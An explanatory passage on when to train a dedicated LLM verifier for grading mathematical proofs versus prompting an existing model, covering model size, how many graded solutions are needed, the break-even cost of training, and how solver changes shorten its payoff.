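Small models gain the most from training. The smallest model that Khalifa and colleagues trained was almost useless as a prompted judge, and the 9-billion-parameter grader above performed at chance before training. If a model can already solve most of the problems, it is worth prompting it carefully before training it, with enough time to think and several different prompts. Many of the strongest models are closed, so developers can't train them freely.

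The choice also depends on how many graded solutions are available. A few hundred are enough to compare prompts and set a threshold, and without them nobody can tell whether a trained or a prompted judge works. Training needs more, usually thousands, which are easy to get in subjects where a program can compare final answers. Where experts have to grade proofs, the first few hundred labels are better used to test prompts, since they can be reused later to check whether a trained verifier does better.

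Training a verifier makes more sense when there are more proofs to check. A trained verifier that matches the twelve-call method with one call saves 11 checks per proof. If training costs as much as a million checks, the savings cover that cost after about 91,000 proofs. A service that checks 1,000 proofs a day would reach that number in three months, while a research group with a few thousand proofs would never recover the cost.

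The service also has to reach that number before it changes its solver or a better judge comes out. If either happens every two months, training never pays for itself in this example, unless the old verifier still works well on the new solver's solutions. The choice is hardest when the verifier supplies rewards for training a solver, because it makes so many checks that training it is attractive, but the solver changes throughout. DeepSeekMath-V2 retrained its verifier on the prover's latest proofs, which is practical only for a developer that can label new proofs automatically.
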